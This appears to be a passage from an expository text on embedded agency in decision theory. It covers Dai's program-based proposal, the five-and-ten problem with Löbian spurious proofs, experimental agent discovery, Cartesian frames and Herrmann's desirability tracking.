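S may be unsure which program describes its world, so Dai gives it a list of them. Let E be a complete history of how all the programs on the list run, and let U(E) be how much S values that history. S returns the output Y with the highest value of

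Σ P_Y(E) U(E), summed over the histories E,

where P_Y(E) is its credence that the programs would run that way if it returned Y.

One of Dai's examples is a short program about a coin toss. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and takes the $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program adds $10,000 if a predictor concludes that S would have returned "give $100" on heads. As with the psychologist's coin earlier, an agent that pays does better on average if the predictor is reliable. Nobody has to label a node as the agent's choice, because S can find the relevant lines by reading the program.

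Several inputs, including the list of world programs, still come from outside. Dai suggests that the default list should contain every mathematical structure, since we can't rule out that they all exist. We then don't have to choose which structures to include, but the agent needs preferences about all of mathematics. Preferences are hard to specify even for a short list. People care about things like their friends and their health, and Dai regards translating these concerns faithfully into preferences about how programs run as a major open problem.

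The probabilities P_Y come from what Dai calls a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which the proposal assumes but doesn't describe. This subroutine serves as the consequence function. S will return only one output on X, so for every other output the subroutine has to estimate what would follow from a mathematical falsehood.

The subroutine also has to find S. S appears by name in the coin-toss program, but a program for our universe would presumably track particles or fields and have no line that calls S. The subroutine would have to recognise that certain particles are carrying out S, or something equivalent to it. MacAskill's doubts about whether two calculators run the same algorithm apply here too. Dai's proposal therefore replaces the problem of the missing node with that of recognising a computation, which is progress only if the second problem is easier.

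### The five-and-ten problem

An obvious way to replace the mathematical intuition with something precise is to have the agent prove what would follow from each output. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show how this can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It has the source code of a very simple universe, which pays it whatever it takes, and also its own source code. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form:

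"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x dollars, and if it takes the $10, it gets y dollars."

Here x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the agent searches for long enough, it will always take the $5, even though this rule seems safe because $10 is more than $5.

The argument relies on Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which states that if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

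1. Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof, and because 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10. In classical logic, an "if" sentence with a false first part is true whatever its second part says, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can itself go through steps 1 to 3, so it can prove this.
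5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though its logic is valid. "If it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so the sentence is no guide to what the agent should do. The agent won't discover the problem by experience, since it never takes the $10.

They admit to cheating slightly, because the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent instead looks for any proof of what each bill would get it, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better bill. In this simple universe it takes the $10, because there is a very short proof that each bill is worth its face value. But we could replace the universe with a more complicated program that does the same thing. The straightforward proof would then be longer,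 while the spurious one would be about as short as before, so the agent would find the spurious one first.

Probabilities alone don't solve the problem. If the agent is slightly uncertain about its own hardware, it has a well-defined conditional probability for each act, but not necessarily a sensible one. It might associate taking the better bill with damage to its circuits, as in Soares's cosmic ray example.

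Another approach is to force the agent to try each act now and then, at moments it can't predict. After enough rounds, it would learn that the $10 bill is worth $10. But it would learn what happens when it takes an act unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it takes the act routinely. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. Suppose the job is worth $50,000 to her and she could steal something worth $500. The interviewer would learn nothing about her character from a single random theft, so in her experiments, stealing would seem to gain her $500. But if she were the sort of person who steals whenever she can, she wouldn't get the job. Like the coin-toss experiment in Newcomb's problem, forced exploration measures the effects of an act and not of a policy.

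People have no difficulty taking the $10. Even someone who thinks they would have to be blind to take the $5 can see that taking it would leave them with less money. Demski and Garrabrant think we don't yet understand how people manage this. The problem looks easy to us partly because we view it from outside. We wrote the universe as a function of what the agent does, so we can replace an agent that does badly with another. To do that, we must already have divided the world into an agent and everything else, which they consider "most of the work".

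### Finding agents by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a way to do some of this dividing by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would behave differently if its behaviour had different effects. A rock that exactly blocks a pipe wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

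In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slips the other way. There is a 90% chance that some cheese is on the right, and otherwise it is on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are as follows, both in this setup and after each of two changes an experimenter might make.

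| | Mouse goes left | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 30% | 70% |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 70% | 30% |
| Mouse slips 75% of the time | 70% | 30% |

A mouse that has learned about either change, for instance over many trials, will start going left. Kenton and colleagues therefore draw a mechanised model, like the ones used earlier to distinguish the decision theories, in which the mouse's decision rule responds to the mechanisms for slipping and for placing the cheese.

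Further experiments show what the response is for. If the experimenter makes the mouse's movements independent of its choice, the mouse no longer has a reason to adapt to where the cheese is. This suggests that it was adapting for the sake of what its choice would lead to. If she instead makes getting the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops adapting to the ice. So it wants the cheese, and its position matters to it only as a means of getting it.

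Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal under five assumptions. Among other things, agents must always respond optimally to a change, break ties consistently, and have separate goals. The procedure can fail without these assumptions. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it treats them as one agent. It can also mistake a person's decision for a chance event if her act doesn't affect her own payoff but her policy does, because other people respond to the policy.

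A thermostat isn't an agent under this test, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, since its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the wiring. A program trained by trial and error usually isn't an agent once training has ended and its policy is frozen, but the training process is.

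The procedure's largest input is the list of variables. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If the modeller leaves out the cheese, the procedure will label the mouse's position as the goal, and if she leaves out the mouse's choice, it will label the resulting movement as the decision. They also discuss a learning system in which one part chooses acts and another estimates how good each act would be. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents and a coarser one shows a single agent, and both are accurate.

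They offer advice on choosing variables, such as that it should be clear how to measure and set each one, but this advice is for a person who already has some idea what she is looking for. In a robot version of the mouse, a list of transistors would probably be of little use, because each transistor switches by the same rule wherever the cheese is. The robot can be seen to adapt only in a description that groups the transistors into something like "which way it turns". The procedure also needs data from many interventions, so the experimenter supplies the causal information as well.

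Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, accepts this sort of relativity. On this view, describing something as an agent is a modelling strategy for compressing a complicated system into a simpler description that predicts it well in some context. This works well for the thermostat, which a repairer and a historian of technology might reasonably describe differently, but it is less helpful for giving advice. Two models of the delivery robot could predict it equally well and still list different options, and the causal formula might then recommend different actions.

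### Cartesian frames

We could study all the ways of drawing a boundary instead of looking for the right one. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild 2021) defines a frame as a set A of acts, a set E of possible environments, and a function that assigns a possible world to every pair of an act and an environment. A frame is much like Savage's table, but the theory is about how frames relate to each other.

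In their example, a driver choosing between a seaside road and a highway discovers a third road through the countryside. The numbers measure how much she likes each result.

| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Her old frame has just the top two rows. Garrabrant and colleagues connect the frames with a *morphism*, which is a pair of functions. One function, g, takes each act in the old frame to an act in the new one. The other, h, goes the opposite way and takes each environment in the new frame to one in the old. Write · for the rule that gives results in the old frame and ⋆ for the rule in the new one. The two functions must satisfy

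a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f, for every old act a and new environment f.

Here g and h match roads and weather by name, and the equation holds because the seaside road and the highway lead to the same results as before. The same mathematics can describe how a sales department is part of a corporation, or how a person who has made a commitment relates to her earlier self, who had more options. It can also compare descriptions at different levels of detail, such as one that includes what Amy had for lunch and another that adds the colour of her socks. This makes it a promising tool for Savage's problem of small worlds.

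The definition of a frame doesn't determine where the boundary should go, though. For Newcomb's problem, Garrabrant and colleagues use "full" and "empty" as the environments, but "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" also satisfy the definition. A causal decision theorist needs other grounds for ruling out the second frame.

The definition doesn't distinguish agents from environments. If we swap the rows and columns of the driver's table, we get another frame, in which the weather is the agent and the roads are its environment. Garrabrant and colleagues start from the idea that an agent can freely choose among her acts. Their theory is very good for keeping track of such choices, but we have to specify who the agent is before we can apply it.

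### Taking choice as basic

One could try to build physics from choices instead of deriving choices from physics. On this agent-first approach, we assume that an agent can act and observe, and define a causal claim as one she could test. For example, she could refute "if I strike this match, it will light" by striking the match and seeing that it doesn't light. "I will strike this match" can't be a law that binds her, because she can refute it at will by not striking the match. Physical laws are claims that would survive any test that any agent could carry out.

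She can then treat her own place in the physical world as a further hypothesis. Suppose she suspects that she runs on a certain computer. If she does, then whatever she does at a given time, the computer does too, so she could refute the hypothesis by doing one thing and finding that the computer did another. Even if the computer follows fixed rules, she can't simulate it and then do the opposite if she runs on it, because the simulation can't finish before it is time for her to act. She finds out what the computer does only by acting, so her freedom to choose doesn't contradict its rules.

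This approach begins with the action, so no action node is missing. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent believes that if she takes the $10, her computer will pick up that bill and she will get $10. She also believes that if she takes the $5, it will pick up that bill and she will get $5, so she takes the $10. But the spurious proof can still arise. If she reasons about her own program and proves that she will take the $5, then "if I take the $10, I get nothing" follows in classical logic, and she needs some rule for ignoring it.

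The approach also takes a list of possible acts and observations as given. If the agent thinks that two computers both match everything she does, she will treat herself as choosing for both, and so will cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma between them. An ordinary causal decision theorist would say that she acts through only one of the computers. The disagreement about what she is deciding is therefore now about which computers she runs on.

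### Deriving control from the agent's attitudes

Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, doesn't want to treat free choice as basic. He asks how an agent could see herself both as part of nature and as someone who decides. He places two requirements on a model of such an agent. *Richness* requires the model to include all her reasoning, even her reasoning about herself. *Austerity* requires it to leave out anything she is certain is impossible.

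Savage's theory fails both requirements, because the agent has no credences about her own acts and has to rank acts that she knows are impossible. Jeffrey made a similar complaint about Frank Ramsey's theory, in which an agent might have to consider a gamble that leads to nuclear war if a coin lands heads and to fine weather if it doesn't. To take this gamble seriously, she would have to suppose that a coin toss could start a war, which would change the beliefs that the gamble was supposed to measure. In Jeffrey's own theory, she only has to evaluate propositions such as "there will be a nuclear war or fine weather next week", which doesn't imply that anything causes either one.

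Herrmann therefore prefers Jeffrey's framework, but he notes that it still fails the richness requirement because it doesn't represent how an agent identifies her options, which are "simply stipulated, from the outside". To remedy this, he looks for signs of control in the agent's own probabilities and desires, an approach he calls desirability tracking. If something is under her control, news that makes it more desirable should also raise the probability she assigns to it.

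Herrmann illustrates this with the titan Hyperion, who is deciding whether to fight the young god Apollo. Hyperion prefers to fight if Apollo is alone, but not if Apollo's sister Artemis joins in. Suppose his credence that she will join in is 0.4, and he expects to find out from a reliable prophet before he has to decide. If he thinks he will act rationally, his credence that he will fight should be 0.6. It would fall to 0 if he learned that Artemis was coming and rise to 1 if he learned that she wasn't. Now suppose rain would spoil her aim. News that she is coming would make rain more desirable to him, but it wouldn't raise his credence that it will rain. So Hyperion's attitudes suggest that he controls whether he fights but not whether it rains.

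This test is elegant because it identifies an agent's options without an action node, a causal graph or a list made by someone else, but it may count too many things as options. A patient might have an excellent doctor who wants exactly what she wants. If she learns that she has a bacterial infection, a prescription for antibiotics becomes both more desirable to her and more probable. Her attitudes track desirability in the same way Hyperion's do, although the doctor decides. Herrmann allows that an agent could meet his condition by accident, and he leaves open whether meeting it is enough for control.

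The test also does not settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem. It could show that an agent regards the number of boxes she takes as up to her, but not what she thinks that number influences.

Herrmann's account also has an odd consequence for simple choices. It says that an agent has a decision to make only if she is not already certain what she will do, so she must expect that she might still learn something that would change her mind. Someone looking at a $5 bill and a $10 bill usually has nothing relevant left to learn. If she is rational and knows it, she is certain that she will take the $10. The five-and-ten problem then disappears, but only because taking the $10 no longer counts as a decision.
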